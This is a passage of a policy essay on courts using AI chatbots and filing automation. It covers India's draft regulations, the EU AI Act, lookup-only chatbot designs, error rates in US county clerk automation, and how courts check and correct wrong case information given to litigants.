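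The yearly audit may not be frequent enough. The National Law University, Jodhpur points out that suppliers may update cloud-hosted models every week, so a tool could change some 50 times between audits. The university proposes cancelling a tool's approval after any material update and requiring a quick reassessment. The Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* raises the same concern and adds that suppliers often update commercial models without public notice. This is an especially serious problem for class approval, because the certificate describes the model that the secretariat tested. If the supplier has since replaced that model, nobody has checked either the new system or its answers.

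The draft also requires courts to conduct audits in-house and forbids them to share source code or data for external audits. That protects confidential material, but the university doubts that court staff have the skills to audit complex models. It suggests that courts could still restrict access to the code while letting vetted outside auditors test how the tool behaves. For a chatbot, these tests are probably more useful than a code review, since an auditor can ask about a postponed hearing without seeing any code.

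Each secretariat must keep a database of AI incidents and share what it learns with other High Courts. Incidents include any erroneous output that harms someone or creates a substantial risk of harm, even indirectly, so a wrong date that the chatbot copied accurately from a docket that was updated late could count. But the officer who supervises the tool is responsible for reporting incidents and may never hear of the mistake. The university wants an online complaint portal with deadlines for resolving complaints. A portal would matter more for chatbots than for most tools, because often only the litigant sees both the answer and its consequences.

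Every High Court would also need a fall-back plan, tested periodically, so that essential work can continue by hand when a tool fails. The plan works when a chatbot goes offline, but staff get no signal to start it when the chatbot keeps answering promptly and wrongly.

### A litigant whom a permitted chatbot misleads

Regulation 52 lets a party harmed by AI apply to the court for a remedy only if regulation 20 prohibits the use that caused the harm. Prohibited uses include deciding cases by algorithm alone and scoring people's risk of reoffending. Regulation 19 permits chatbots, so a litigant who misses a hearing because of one would ordinarily have no claim under regulation 52.

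The National Law University, Jodhpur objects to this limit and gives the example of an AI-translated order that nobody verified. It also objects that the party must apply to the same court that used the AI and cannot appeal. It proposes extending the procedure to any breach of the regulations and sending complaints about a court's own tools to a higher court.

The gap is only partial. High Courts may write procedures for grievances about AI in general, and a national body would hear such grievances and recommend action. Regulation 53 preserves remedies under other laws, which the university takes to include constitutional petitions to the High Courts and the Supreme Court. A litigant could also argue that the chatbot was prohibited, since regulation 20 bans any "unexplainable" system that may materially affect a party's rights. But if that argument succeeded, most chatbots built on language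 models could be prohibited too, even though regulation 19 seems to allow them.

Supporters of system-level checking accept that some wrong answers will reach litigants, and argue that the benefit to everyone else justifies this. That trade-off is fair only if litigants who miss a hearing because of a wrong answer can easily get it reopened. The draft makes it easier for courts to skip checking individual answers, but leaves litigants to find a remedy elsewhere.

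### Objections to the draft, and its status

India's Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association wants more human checking than the draft requires. According to LiveLaw, it recommended both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop safeguards for all AI outputs that courts use. It would keep AI out of functions that directly affect litigants until adequate safeguards exist. It also argued that administrative decisions, such as which urgent cases to list first or which filings are defective, can substantially affect people's rights.

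The association is right, and the university agrees, that administrative tools are not always low risk. The label "administrative" covers both stationery orders and summonses, so it is a poor guide to how much harm a tool could do. The association's remedy, requiring staff to approve every output, is less convincing because the association also warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. If busy staff defer to the software, they may approve many outputs but correct few errors.

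The university would keep a narrow form of class approval. It asked the court to delete the written waiver because it feared that overburdened officers would use it routinely. It would still let staff skip verification for clerical tasks that the secretariat has certified in advance, and it would limit chatbots to procedural information, help with finding services, and administrative queries. The draft's academic critics therefore accept class approval in principle and disagree mainly about how widely it should apply.

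When the Supreme Court Observer asked Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate, about the greatest danger of using AI to list cases, Dwivedi replied, "None that I foresee." Dwivedi thought the software would at least scrutinise every case uniformly, but warned that it would have only the information lawyers put in their pleadings, which may be slanted.

There is also a dispute about whether the Supreme Court can impose the regulations at all. The association and JNU, a university in Delhi, point out that the draft does not identify the legal power behind it, and that High Courts have their own power to make procedural rules.

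The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) moved the deadline for comments from June 20 to July 15. Justice P.S. Narasimha, who chairs the AI committee, promised the association extensive deliberation. The regulations were apparently still a draft on November 24, when the Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026) called them a draft. Even after they are adopted, each High Court's chief justice would choose when they take effect in that court and the courts below it.

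### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also separates court administration from judging, but does so by exempting most administration from its strict rules. The Supreme Court Observer, comparing the Act with India's draft, notes that the EU law classes many judicial uses of AI as high-risk and attaches extra compliance duties to them. The high-risk category covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Act's preamble excludes purely ancillary administrative tasks that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments.

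The Act separately requires providers to design chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act as passed in 2024 applies both this duty and the high-risk rules on courts from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

### The tenant's question under each scheme

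When the tenant asks whether Tuesday's hearing is still on, the February version of the consortium's scheme suggests minimal risk, because the chatbot is retrieving data from a court record and the scheme explicitly lists data retrieval as minimal risk. The court would have to monitor the chatbot and disclose that it uses AI. One could still argue for high risk, since a wrong date may affect the tenant's rights.

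The August version points to moderate risk. The answer goes to the public, so the internal-use exception doesn't apply, and stating a date doesn't require the legal interpretation that the high level involves. But moderate risk is a poor fit, because the consortium describes moderate-risk errors as ones that diligent people can usually find and correct, and nobody at the court is checking answers at 9 p.m.

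In India the question would count as administrative, so a certified chatbot could answer it without a prior check. The secretariat could not use its fast route to approve the chatbot, because that route excludes tools that handle parties' personal data. The chatbot clause also may not cover the question, since it permits chatbots that help people use court services and understand procedure but does not mention case status. Under the EU Act the chatbot would probably fall outside the high-risk category, since it isn't helping a judge interpret or apply the law, and the tenant would mainly be entitled to know that it is AI.

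The tenant may then ask, "So do I still need to file a response?" Answering this means applying procedural rules to the tenant's own case, which probably moves the conversation from moderate to high risk under the August scheme. In India, the oversight would stay the same if the chatbot's approval covered procedural questions, but regulation 11 would require a separate approval if the existing one covered only hearing dates. The chatbot will answer both questions in the same window within a few seconds, unless the court has built it to stop after the first.

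## The case for limiting what the system may say

A court could build its chatbot to give a tenant the hearing date but refuse questions about filing a response. People who favour this approach think limiting the chatbot to a narrow task is the safest control. It would show the docket entry word for word, with its source and the time of its last update, and a person would handle anything that needs interpretation.

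Limiting the program to copying from the docket prevents some errors that reviewers and testers would otherwise have to find. A program that can only copy a date cannot invent a video link or misread "continued". A second program can also check every answer without a human reader, by comparing the tenant's screen with the docket character by character. The two remaining risks are that the software finds the wrong case or that the docket is updated late.

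### Legal information and legal advice

Court staff already face a limit on what they may say. In 1995, Greacen reported in *No Legal Advice From Court Personnel* that visitors to almost any American clerk's office were likely to see a sign saying staff could not give legal advice. But clerks had no workable definition of legal advice. Appeal judges had declined to define the practice of law and decided each case separately, so clerks who wanted to be safe withheld help.

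Greacen, a former court administrator, proposed basing the rule on impartiality. Staff could explain the process to both sides but had to leave every decision to the litigant. *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (Greacen, 2022) reported that 38 states and the District of Columbia had explicitly adopted guidance or training based on the distinction.

Greacen defines legal information as facts about the law and the legal process, and legal advice as a recommendation about what someone should do to further their own interests. Staff can usually answer questions that start with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "how", but not questions that contain "should" or "whether". A desk card from Illinois Courts (2025) defines advice more broadly, as guidance on a person's rights and obligations "in light of their unique facts and circumstances". Telling a tenant that a response is required is not a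 recommendation, but under the Illinois definition it could still be advice if it depends on the facts of the tenant's case.

Greacen thought misinformation was not the main danger, because court staff know procedure well enough that lawyers ask them about it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, so supporters of a narrow task can hold software to a tighter limit than clerks. Many courts now treat explaining an order or calculating a deadline as information that staff may give, but software that did either would go beyond the record.

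### From a hearing date to a missed deadline

Greacen's word test is a poor guide for software. "When is my response due?" starts with "when", but answering it may require choosing a rule and counting days. A better test is whether the complete answer is already in the record.

| Question | What the answer requires | Who answers under a lookup-only design |
|---|---|---|
| When is my hearing? | Copying the date, time and courtroom | Software |
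| Was my filing accepted? | Copying the filing's status, if the court records one | Software gives the status; a clerk explains its effect |
| When is my response due? | Copying a due date, if a clerk has entered one; otherwise choosing a rule and counting days | Software if the date is there; otherwise a clerk |
| Have I missed my deadline? | Applying the rule to facts such as when the tenant received the papers | A clerk can help count days; a judge settles any dispute |
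| Should I file late or try to settle? | Weighing the tenant's interests | A lawyer |

The word "accepted" in the filing question is ambiguous. On a docket, it may mean only that the clerk took the document in. The tenant may think it means that the response was on time, or even that the judge agreed with it. The software could add a staff-approved sentence saying that acceptance does not settle whether a filing was on time.

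Determining a deadline takes more than a lookup when the facts are disputed. Suppose a tenant had five days to respond after receiving the papers. The docket records that they arrived on a Friday, but the tenant says Monday. Software that counted from Friday would resolve that dispute in the landlord's favor. The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations define adjudication as applying law to facts to determine a party's rights or obligations.

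Courts can let the system answer some additional questions by storing more answers. The US bankruptcy courts' phone line can read out the last day to file a proof of claim, a creditor's formal request for payment, because the database already holds the date. If clerks entered response dates in eviction cases, software could report those too.

### Building a lookup

The bankruptcy phone line gives out case information without a language model. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin's *Multi-Court Voice Case Information System*, callers choose a court and a search method, then key in a case number, a name or a tax number. A computer finds the case and reads out a fixed list of fields, including the judge's name, the case status and the date of the creditors' meeting. Callers cannot ask what the information means, so the system never has to refuse to explain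 it.

India's Supreme Court put a similar design on its website in May 2026. Its *Launch of ‘Su-Sahayak’ Chatbot* (2026) includes a manual for what the court calls an AI-powered chatbot. The chatbot opens with five buttons. A user who presses "Case Status" picks a search method, such as case number or party name, enters the details, and sees the judges assigned, the stage of the case and the date of the latest order. Other buttons lead to hearing lists and to a download link for the order, so a litigant can read the source. The manual does not list a time of last update among the details shown.

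Menus can frustrate people who don't know which button to press. A court could accept typed questions and use a language model only to identify the topic, such as recognising that "is tmrw still on" is about a hearing. Ordinary software would then fetch the date and display it in a fixed template. The model might choose the wrong template, but it could not change the date. Showing the case number and the parties' names beside the answer would help the user notice if the software had found the wrong case.

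The Cuyahoga County Juvenile Court in Ohio lets staff give out public case information but not confidential information. Software should apply the same rule before it searches, so that a sealed or confidential record never reaches the screen. A party to a confidential case would first have to prove who they are, for example with a login.

A case number alone is weak proof of identity. US immigration courts ask for a person's alien registration number, which appears in all correspondence from the immigration authorities, according to *Automated Case Information*, a page from the agency that runs the courts (EOIR). Anyone with one of these letters could enter the number.

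The same lookup shows how a safe refusal can mislead. ICE's handout *Court Case Status* explains that the system finds no case if proceedings have not started or if the person has a protected status. Giving the same reply in both situations helps keep protected cases private, but someone with a hearing may conclude that they have none. The message "We can't show a case here. Please contact the court" would reveal no more and be less likely to mislead.

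### Refusal and handover

A chatbot that refuses a question should direct the litigant to other help, as court staff already do. The Minnesota Judicial Branch's *What Court Staff Can and Cannot Do for You* tells the public that staff have instructions not to answer when they don't know, and may refer people elsewhere. Greacen advises staff never to mention "legal advice", because the phrase invites an argument about what it means, and to answer a related question instead. For example, someone who asks whether to settle can get a handout on preparing for trial. Likewise, a chatbot could reply to "Should I file a response?" with a link to the court's eviction instructions and the clerk's phone number.

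A court can keep a chatbot from answering a question more reliably by leaving it off a menu than by telling a language model to refuse it. eCourtDate's *How to create a chatbot* describes response templates for fallback and escalation, and "skills" that look up a case or transfer the user to a person. Staff write guidance telling the AI when to use each one. The language model still has to recognise when that guidance applies, so it may answer an unusually worded question that the court meant it to refuse. Courts can also limit a chatbot to one subject, as Alaska's court system did with its probate chatbot.

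Miami's SANDI combines a menu, free conversation and handover to staff. The Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida launched it in July 2022 to help people find forms, courtroom Zoom numbers and case information, with an initial focus on family court. In *SANDI*, Sigler (2023), the court's public relations director, reports that SANDI started with 35 question-and-answer pairs and a separate "action knowledge base" of 826 questions. It can connect a user to a staff member by live chat or, after hours, queue the question for staff to see on the next business day.

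Live chats with the family court's self-help staff fell from about 950 a month to about 55. The chief judge took this as a sign that people were finding what they needed. That may be right, but the number would also fall if people gave up. Sigler gives no figures on whether the answers were correct.

SANDI is also less restricted than supporters of a strict lookup would want. It had "synthesized" answers to 120 further questions from its conversations with the public, and Sigler does not say whether staff approved them first. Users often typed out their whole story, which the vendor's technology chief attributed partly to SANDI's human-looking avatar. A court that wants people to ask only for dates should probably not use such an avatar.

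Handing questions over to staff also requires enough staff to answer them. New Hampshire's courts run a staffed information center that answers questions about case status and how to file. It handled six million inquiries in 14 years, according to Manchester Ink Link's *NH Judicial Branch Information Center*, or about 430,000 a year. A queue like SANDI's would not help the tenant much, because staff would not see Monday night's question until the morning of the hearing.

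### Which record governs

A lookup should tell the litigant which record to rely on if two disagree. In many courts, a notice could say that the docket overrides anything the chatbot displays. In US immigration courts, however, the paper notice takes priority. Documented (2023), a news outlet, quotes the online system's disclaimer that its information is "provided for convenience only". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Check Case Status* calls hearing notices and other court documents the official source.

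That order of priority can fail. In January 2019 the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) warned that the government was issuing notices to appear, the documents that start deportation cases, with hearing dates that seemed to be fake. AILA's *Practice Alert* (2019) passed on advice to check the automated phone line. For people who received these notices, the phone line was the better source, even though it was offered only for convenience. Whatever its legal effect, a disclaimer should therefore also include a contact for people who find that the sources conflict.

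The time of last update needs careful wording too. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Voice Case Information Service* describes an older phone service in Oregon that refreshed its data every two hours. Hawaii's hearing search updates in real time as staff enter dates, according to the Hawaii State Judiciary's *Upcoming Court Hearings Search Function Now Available on eCourt Kokua*. Neither update schedule accounts for the delay before a clerk enters an order. On Monday evening, the message "Docket checked at 9 p.m." would be true but would wrongly reassure the tenant. "This docket includes orders received by 2 p.m." would warn the tenant that a later order might be missing.

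### Keeping generative AI away from the public

The strictest version of this position keeps generative AI out of public-facing tools altogether. The clerk's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, took this approach in October 2023. Chien, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *How LLMs Can Help Address the Access to Justice Gap* that the office's employees used ChatGPT and other generative tools internally, but its head of innovation stressed that none of these tools dealt with the public.

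Arkansas restricts the data instead. In December 2025, the Arkansas Supreme Court (2025) adopted an order that forbids clerks, their staff and others with access to internal case systems from intentionally exposing internal court data to generative AI that uses a public model. The order does not ban public-facing chatbots, and a court could still run one on a model it controls. People bound by the order can also ask a court committee to approve a research project.

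The UK Ministry of Justice's *Justice Chatbots* classes public-facing assistants as an idea the ministry is still "scanning", because of risks to accuracy, accountability and trust. Even so, the ministry is developing one for people in disputes over child arrangements.

A ban would take little away from people with simple questions about case status, because phone lines and menus can answer those without generative AI. People with questions about procedure would lose more. Chien and colleagues used Arizona court web pages to build a chatbot that could explain a tenant's options in an eviction. Martinson (2024) notes in *How Courts Can Use Generative AI To Help Pro Se Litigants* that the chatbot also sometimes gave inaccurate information, so supporters of a ban could cite the same experiment.

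India's draft regulations would make it harder for a court to ban an AI tool. A court that refused to allow one would have to record its reasons in writing and restrict the tool only as far as the problem required. A court worried about invented hearing dates might have to limit a chatbot to lookups instead of banning it.

### Three objections

A word-for-word record may be useless to someone who can't understand it. Before SANDI's launch, a Miami court official met a man in a courthouse lobby holding a notice written only in English, which he could not read. He had driven to the only address on it, the court's disability office, but his hearing was on Zoom in 20 minutes and he had no phone. Staff took him to a court laptop in time.

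Supporters can reply that machine rewording has its own risks. *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (Thyagarajan and Joshi, 2026) reports an Indian Supreme Court judge's example of AI translating "leave granted", which means permission to appeal, as approval of a holiday. Since clerks choose many docket entries from a list of codes, staff could write a plain explanation of each code once and have people translate it. This would work for "hearing continued", but unusual details that a clerk types by hand would still need a person.

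Refusals may also send people to tools that the court doesn't control. *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court* (Ebron, 2026) announced free litigation guidance inside ChatGPT for people in all 50 states. If the court's chatbot won't discuss a response, the tenant can ask the plugin within a minute. British judicial guidance, which Chien and colleagues cite, warns that people without lawyers rarely have the skills to check a chatbot's legal information.

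A court can fairly argue that people will trust its mistakes more than ChatGPT's. But limiting the system's answers for this reason protects the court more than the tenant, who may act on a wrong answer from either source. The National Center for State Courts' *How to talk to your court users about AI* advises staff to steer people towards trusted sources, including local self-help chatbots. The objection that limits mainly protect the court is therefore strongest when the system only refuses to answer, and weaker when the court also offers clear instructions and a person who can answer soon.

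The hardest objection to a lookup-only design is that it gives wrong answers when the court record is out of date, even if it copies the record exactly. During the pandemic, EOIR warned that its automated system might not show the current status or hearing date of postponed cases until the court issued a new notice. The tenant's docket is also out of date on Monday evening.

Faster data entry would help more than better chatbot wording. A pilot of electronic traffic citations cut processing from 7–10 days to 24–48 hours in participating municipalities in Cook County, Illinois, according to the Clerk of the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Customer Service Call Center*. A court could have the judge's staff enter postponements of next-morning hearings directly, before they leave for the day.

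## How courts organise the checks

Courts have detailed working arrangements for docketing, where a new filing can wait in a queue until someone looks at it. A live chatbot's answers can't wait for review, so staff have to check the chatbot before launch and its answers after they have gone out.

### From filing to docket entry

In Texas, people file court documents electronically in "envelopes", each holding one or more filings. A clerk opens the envelope, compares the details the filer typed with the document itself, accepts the filing or sends it back, and makes the docket entry. Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a set of slides from a court software vendor, describes five programs that do this in sequence. The first monitors the queue and locks new envelopes for automated review. The second downloads the document and identifies its type.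 The third compares the filer's details with the document to determine the next step. The fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing, and the fifth updates the docket in the clerk's system. The Texas Judicial Council (2024) also describes the Tarrant County software as verifying and accepting filings.

The last step is mostly typing. Court Technology Bulletin (2017) reported that CSI, the software's original maker, promised its robots would enter data without mistakes. Errors are more likely in the second and third steps, where the software has to interpret a document. If it mistakes a request to postpone a hearing for an ordinary letter, the entry will be wrong even if the typing is accurate.

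### Confidence scores and exception queues

A court that uses confidence scores sets a threshold, and any filing that scores below it goes to an exception queue for a clerk to review. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings. With a threshold of 80, clerks might review 100 of them, and the software might get 30 of the other 900 wrong. Raising the threshold to 95 might increase the number of reviews to 400 and reduce the software's errors to 6 in the remaining 600. Clerks would then do 300 more reviews to avoid 24 errors, or about 12 reviews per error. That is worth doing to avoid a wrong hearing date, but perhaps not to avoid a wrong title on a routine certificate, so a court could set a higher threshold for dates than for titles.

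A threshold works only if high scores usually go with correct answers. To find out whether they do, staff have to check every filing for a while, including those that scored well. Palm Beach County's early double-checking served this purpose. Brunette reports in *Humanizing Justice* that in a 2018 pilot, staff trained the software on hundreds of documents of a few types and found it 98 to 99 per cent accurate.

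In Maricopa County, Arizona, two systems read each scanned paper filing and compare confidence levels to determine whether a person should review it, according to the Clerk of the Superior Court's *AI Initiative*. If one system reads a particular detail more reliably, it can act as the tie-breaker for that detail. Disagreement between the systems is a useful warning, but both may make the same mistake, such as misreading a smudged date.

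When a Maricopa clerk corrects a detail, the correction retrains the software. Smart Cities Connect describes a similar arrangement in Charlotte County, Florida, where staff review any filing that is in question. Retraining saves clerks from fixing the same error repeatedly, but if a clerk makes a wrong correction, the software can repeat that mistake in later filings.

A more cautious design treats every entry as a proposal. VIDIZMO, a software vendor, describes a clerk accepting a high-confidence proposal with one click, and argues that checking a filled-in field is faster and less error-prone than the work it replaces. This counts as review before release, though a click doesn't show how carefully the clerk checked the entry.

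Courts also limit the risk by choosing which filings to automate first. Tyler Technologies' *Tarrant County Clerk* reports that the county began with high-volume documents that carry no fee. According to Sal (2026), in *How Dallas County Scaled AI Without Sacrificing Oversight*, clerks there could validate the results on simpler filings before the county automated more. The court in Stanislaus County, California, started with criminal filings and receives over 15,000 of them a year. In Tyler Technologies' *Granting a Day in Court*, the court's IT manager says the software only does defined tasks such as reading documents, extracting details and filling in fields.

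### Volumes and error rates

Most of the published figures come from Tyler Technologies, which now owns CSI. They appear in the Tarrant slides and in two Tyler publications, *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale* and *Vision and Control*, which covers Fulton County, Georgia. Sal, who runs Tyler's AI automation, gives recent numbers for Palm Beach in *On the Docket* (2025).

| County | Volume | What the software handles | Reported benefit |
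|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach, Florida | Over 50,000 automated documents a month | All of these, with human review of about half | $1.9 million a year |
| Tarrant, Texas | 171,657 filings in the year to April 2024 | 31,113 of them | Intake cut from 48 hours to minutes |
| Dallas, Texas | Nearly 200,000 envelopes a month | 90 per cent of district family and civil filings, 70 per cent of county probate and civil filings | Judges get documents within a day |
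| Fulton, Georgia | Nearly 12,000 automated documents a month | 93 per cent with no human touch | 5,400 staff hours since launch |

None of these shares measures accuracy. Fulton County's 93 per cent is the proportion of work that no clerk touched, and it could rise if the court lowered its threshold and let more mistakes through. Dallas's percentages are hard to interpret because they may cover only the filing codes already automated, and the county expects to double its automated volume by adding the rest. In Tarrant County, the software sent between 1 and 2 per cent of filings back to the people who filed them, which is not an error rate.

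*AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), a guide from the National Center for State Courts, describes a Texas court whose software initially got about 60 per cent of filings right, before it had learned from the court's own data. The court used it for one type of case. Staff reviewed its decisions and gave feedback, spending less time on this as the software improved. The case study draws on an interview with Casey Kennedy, who directs information services for the state's courts.

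NCSC's *Improving document processing with automation* puts the later accuracy at almost 95 per cent and calls this better than human performance, but gives no figure for human accuracy. At that rate, automation would make more than 1,500 mistakes a year in Tarrant County's 31,113 filings before staff corrected any. Sal mentions another county that reached 85 per cent on simple, low-volume filings and took this as a sign that it could automate more. A typical filing of this kind is a change of address, and a court that gets about one in seven wrong could send hearing notices to the wrong home.

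Checking a sample leaves most errors in place. Palm Beach's software handled about 12,000 filings a week when the office was reviewing a 15 per cent sample. If the software got 1 to 2 per cent wrong, as in the pilot, it made 120 to 240 mistakes a week, of which the sample would have contained 18 to 36. That is enough for staff to tell whether the software is getting worse, but about 100 to 200 mistakes a week would stay on the docket until somebody noticed them.

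By December 2025, people were reviewing about half of the software's work in Palm Beach. Sal doesn't explain why the proportion is well above 15 per cent. The office had been adding new types of filing, and unfamiliar filings probably get lower scores. At one minute each, 25,000 reviews a month would take about 417 hours, the work of two to three full-time staff.

The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Annual Budget* for the year starting October 2024 reports that the office processes about 40 per cent of court filings with AI. Tyler's 2024 slides describe more than 40 per cent as "hands off". If people review half of what the software handles, the hands-off share would be closer to 20 per cent.

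According to the budget, the office made 99 per cent of docket entries in circuit civil cases, which cover the larger lawsuits, within three business days in 2021. The share fell to 74 per cent in 2023, below the state's 80 per cent standard, after a rush of lawsuits ahead of a change in injury law. It recovered to 94 per cent in 2024, which the office credits to automation and cross-training. Staff had also agreed standard docket codes with the court's administrators so that the software could process more entries. Automation probably helped the recovery, but it had been running since 2018 and did not prevent the drop.

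The same office now uses AI to review applications for indigency, in which people ask the court to recognise that they cannot afford court costs, according to the Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025). A mistake in this review could harm an applicant much more than a mistitled document would, so a 15 per cent sample would be a weak check.

NCSC's *Process automation guidance for courts* names Washington, D.C., and Palm Beach as places where courts automate routine tasks, but does not describe how staff in either place check the results.

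Clerks can send filings that contain filers' errors to a corrections queue, but since July 1, 2025, Florida's Supreme Court has allowed this only for a limited number of reasons (Duval County Clerk, *Important Notice for All Electronic Filers*, 2025). The Collier County Clerk's *The End of the Safety Net* warns that filers' errors can now delay hearings and put invalid information into official records. Software may still detect a mismatch between a form and a document, but Florida clerks have fewer ways to act on it.

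### Staff time and cost

Tyler estimates that a Texas clerk takes 2.15 minutes on average to review and process an envelope in the state's filing system. At 9.4 million envelopes a year, that equals the work of about 161 full-time staff. Tarrant County's software handled 23,861 envelopes in a year, which at 2.15 minutes each would save 855 hours, less than half of one full-time job. The true saving is probably larger, because the software also makes the docket entry. Automating complex filings also saves more time per filing. Sal estimates that a petition for guardianship or an estate inventory takes a clerk 10 to 15 minutes.

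In November 2025 Collin County, Texas, considered buying the software. In *Tyler Technologies AI Document Automation for District and County Clerk*, Skipworth (2025) asked the county's commissioners to approve $630,400, with $315,200 coming from each of two clerks' offices. Tyler's estimates assume that a clerk costs $50,000 a year, so the same money would employ about 12 clerks for a year. At that rate, Tarrant County's 855 hours would be worth only about $20,000. A court would need far more volume, or large savings on data entry, to recover a price like Collin County's.

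Faster docketing can also create work for other staff. The Texas court in NCSC's guide used to run its software all weekend, and employees arrived on Monday to find two and a half days' worth of approved filings. They felt permanently behind, so the court now runs it only in business hours. Fulton County's software runs all the time and handles 56 per cent of its documents after hours. After-hours docketing would help the tenant only if the software also handled judges' orders. The published accounts mostly describe documents filed by the parties, so an order signed at 4 p.m. might still wait for a clerk.

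### Translations, transcripts and notices

Translations and transcripts take longer to check than docket entries. A translation needs a reviewer who reads both languages, and checking a transcript against the recording takes at least an hour for each hour of the hearing. India's draft regulations, which the courts have not yet adopted, propose certifying transcripts. A litigant who found an error would then know which officer had approved the text.

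Some offices use people to write or maintain their translations. The Maricopa clerk's chatbot, Cleo, uses translation software only on what people type, and native speakers maintain all its Spanish responses. If the software mistranslates a question, Cleo may give the wrong answer, but the answer will be in correct Spanish and the user may notice that it doesn't fit the question. Palm Beach hired a professional translator for its materials in Spanish and Haitian Creole.

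Hearing notices are easier to check because most of the wording never changes. A person can approve the template once, and after that a clerk or a second program only needs to compare the names, date and courtroom with the judge's order.

When a creditor in Fulton County files a document confirming that a debtor has paid a judgment, software now writes to all the parties, alerts the treasury team and closes the case. Staff used to do this themselves. The county's staff worked with Tyler to write the rules and tested the software one document at a time before launch, but Tyler doesn't describe anyone reading each notification before it goes out. If the software closed the wrong case, the mistake could reach the docket, the treasury and the parties at once.

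### EVA and other tools for staff

A court can also put an employee between the software and the public. EVA, a chatbot at the Orange County Superior Court in California, answers questions from court staff, who then help litigants. It finds answers in the court's written procedures and cites its sources. EVA started with civil procedure and now also covers criminal, probate, family and juvenile matters. About half of the court's entry-level staff had been in their roles for less than two years, and many served the public with little preparation. This account comes from NCSC's case study, which is based on an interview with Darren Dang, a former senior administrator at the court.

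The court's own technology team built EVA. Subject experts and analysts from the departments tested its accuracy, and a small group used it before the court offered it more widely. Staff can rate an answer as correct, partially correct or far from correct. Subject experts monitor these ratings and update the procedures when necessary. Only a small group, such as supervisors and managers, can access the conversation logs. Keeping the procedures current was already part of the training and analyst teams' jobs, so the court counted little extra cost. It did not formally compare costs and benefits.

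This arrangement protects litigants because an employee can ask what the person means, open the procedure that EVA cites, and phone a colleague if something looks wrong. For the tenant's question, the employee could call the judge's staff. However, the new employees who need EVA most are the least likely to recognise a bad answer. The court encouraged staff to consult EVA before asking a supervisor, and supervisors to send questions back to EVA, which removes an experienced person from some of the checks. It would be safer to exempt questions about deadlines from this practice. The case study gives no accuracy rate, so it is hard to tell how well the arrangement works.

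EVA also revealed that many of the court's procedures were outdated or inconsistent, and the court began reviewing them more regularly. The court hopes eventually to open EVA to the public, with answers in languages such as Spanish and Vietnamese, but an employee would then no longer check the answers.

NCSC's guide also describes a Nevada portal that checks guardians' financial reports for signs of fraud and alerts the court. The portal was due to launch in October 2025, so the guide covers its design and testing but not its results.

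New York's courts have concentrated on their own staff first. The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), by the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, describes a two-month pilot of Microsoft's Copilot Chat with more than 200 judges and employees. The vast majority of the feedback was positive, although users can like a tool that makes mistakes. The committee has subcommittees on public access and court administration, but it gave priority to rules for users because judges, staff and litigants were already using AI. According to the report, people should not use generative tools to draft communications about sensitive topics, and supervisors can forbid the use of an approved tool for a particular task. The head of a clerk's office could therefore allow Copilot for meeting notes and ban it for messages about hearings.

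### Checking live answers

Before a chatbot goes live, staff can write a set of test questions and agree on the correct answers. Counter staff are well placed to do this because they know how people phrase their questions. If grading each answer takes five minutes, one round of a 91-question set like Alaska's takes about seven and a half hours. A named official can then review the results and approve the launch.

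Each round of the test takes a day's work, so a court can repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model. Staff should compare the old and new answers one by one, because an update can raise the overall score even if it gets an answer wrong that used to be right.

After launch, staff can read conversation logs. In Maricopa County, the office retrains its chatbot, Cleo, every day on conversations it could not handle, and people review messages from users who seem frustrated. Neither method is likely to find a plausible wrong answer. If Cleo gave a tenant an outdated hearing date, the tenant would probably type "thanks" and leave. The office also tracks "containment", counting a conversation as a success if the user didn't ask for a person, so this one would qualify. To find such errors, staff would have to compare a random sample of ordinary conversations with the court's records.

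Cleo offers help from a person by web chat, text, email and phone, but only in business hours. According to NACo's *Tarrant County Clerk Live Chat* (2020), the Tarrant County clerk's office introduced a live chat in September 2019 that let people write directly to clerks and had a bot for common questions. Clerks dealt with nearly 1,000 customers in the first month. Tarrant County's *County Clerk Awards and Recognition* lists a 2025 award for a large language model in the live chat.

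### Telling people about a wrong answer

Courts can already correct the docket, for example through the corrective entries that Indiana's clerks add. Correcting a chatbot's answer is harder because the court has to work out who received it. If the court has saved the chatbot's answers with their case numbers, staff who find an error can search for everyone who got the same answer and send them the right one. They should also tell the judge, who might otherwise rule against someone who missed a hearing because of the error.

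The number of people to contact could be large. The Palm Beach clerk's budget reports that its chatbot assisted 49,985 customers with 87 per cent accuracy. If the other 13 per cent got a wrong answer, about 6,500 people would need a correction. The true number may be lower, because the budget doesn't define accuracy and some failures may have been questions the chatbot couldn't answer.

Many of these people may be impossible to reach. Maricopa's figures show 10,489 users a month on web chat and only 108 by text, smart speaker and phone combined. Unlike a text message, a web chat usually doesn't give the court the user's phone number. A chatbot that gives out hearing dates could ask for a number or email address and promise to use it only for corrections. Palm Beach's long-term goals include sending electronic hearing notices, with proof of delivery, to people without lawyers in criminal and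 traffic cases. Once that system exists, it could also send corrections.

Courts could send some corrections before anyone discovers that the chatbot was wrong. If a clerk enters the tenant's postponement at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the new docket entry could trigger an immediate text to everyone who has asked about that hearing since the judge signed the order.

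## What wrong case information does to litigants, and what due process requires

A wrong filing fee usually means a second trip to the counter. Wrong information about an eviction hearing may only waste a tenant's morning, but if it causes the tenant to miss the hearing, the landlord can ask for a default judgment (a ruling against a party who did not respond or appear), and the tenant may lose the home.

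The disagreement over human checking is partly about how bad mistakes in case information are and who should bear the consequences. American law sets a demanding standard for official notices, but it often leaves the loss with the person who relied on wrong information.

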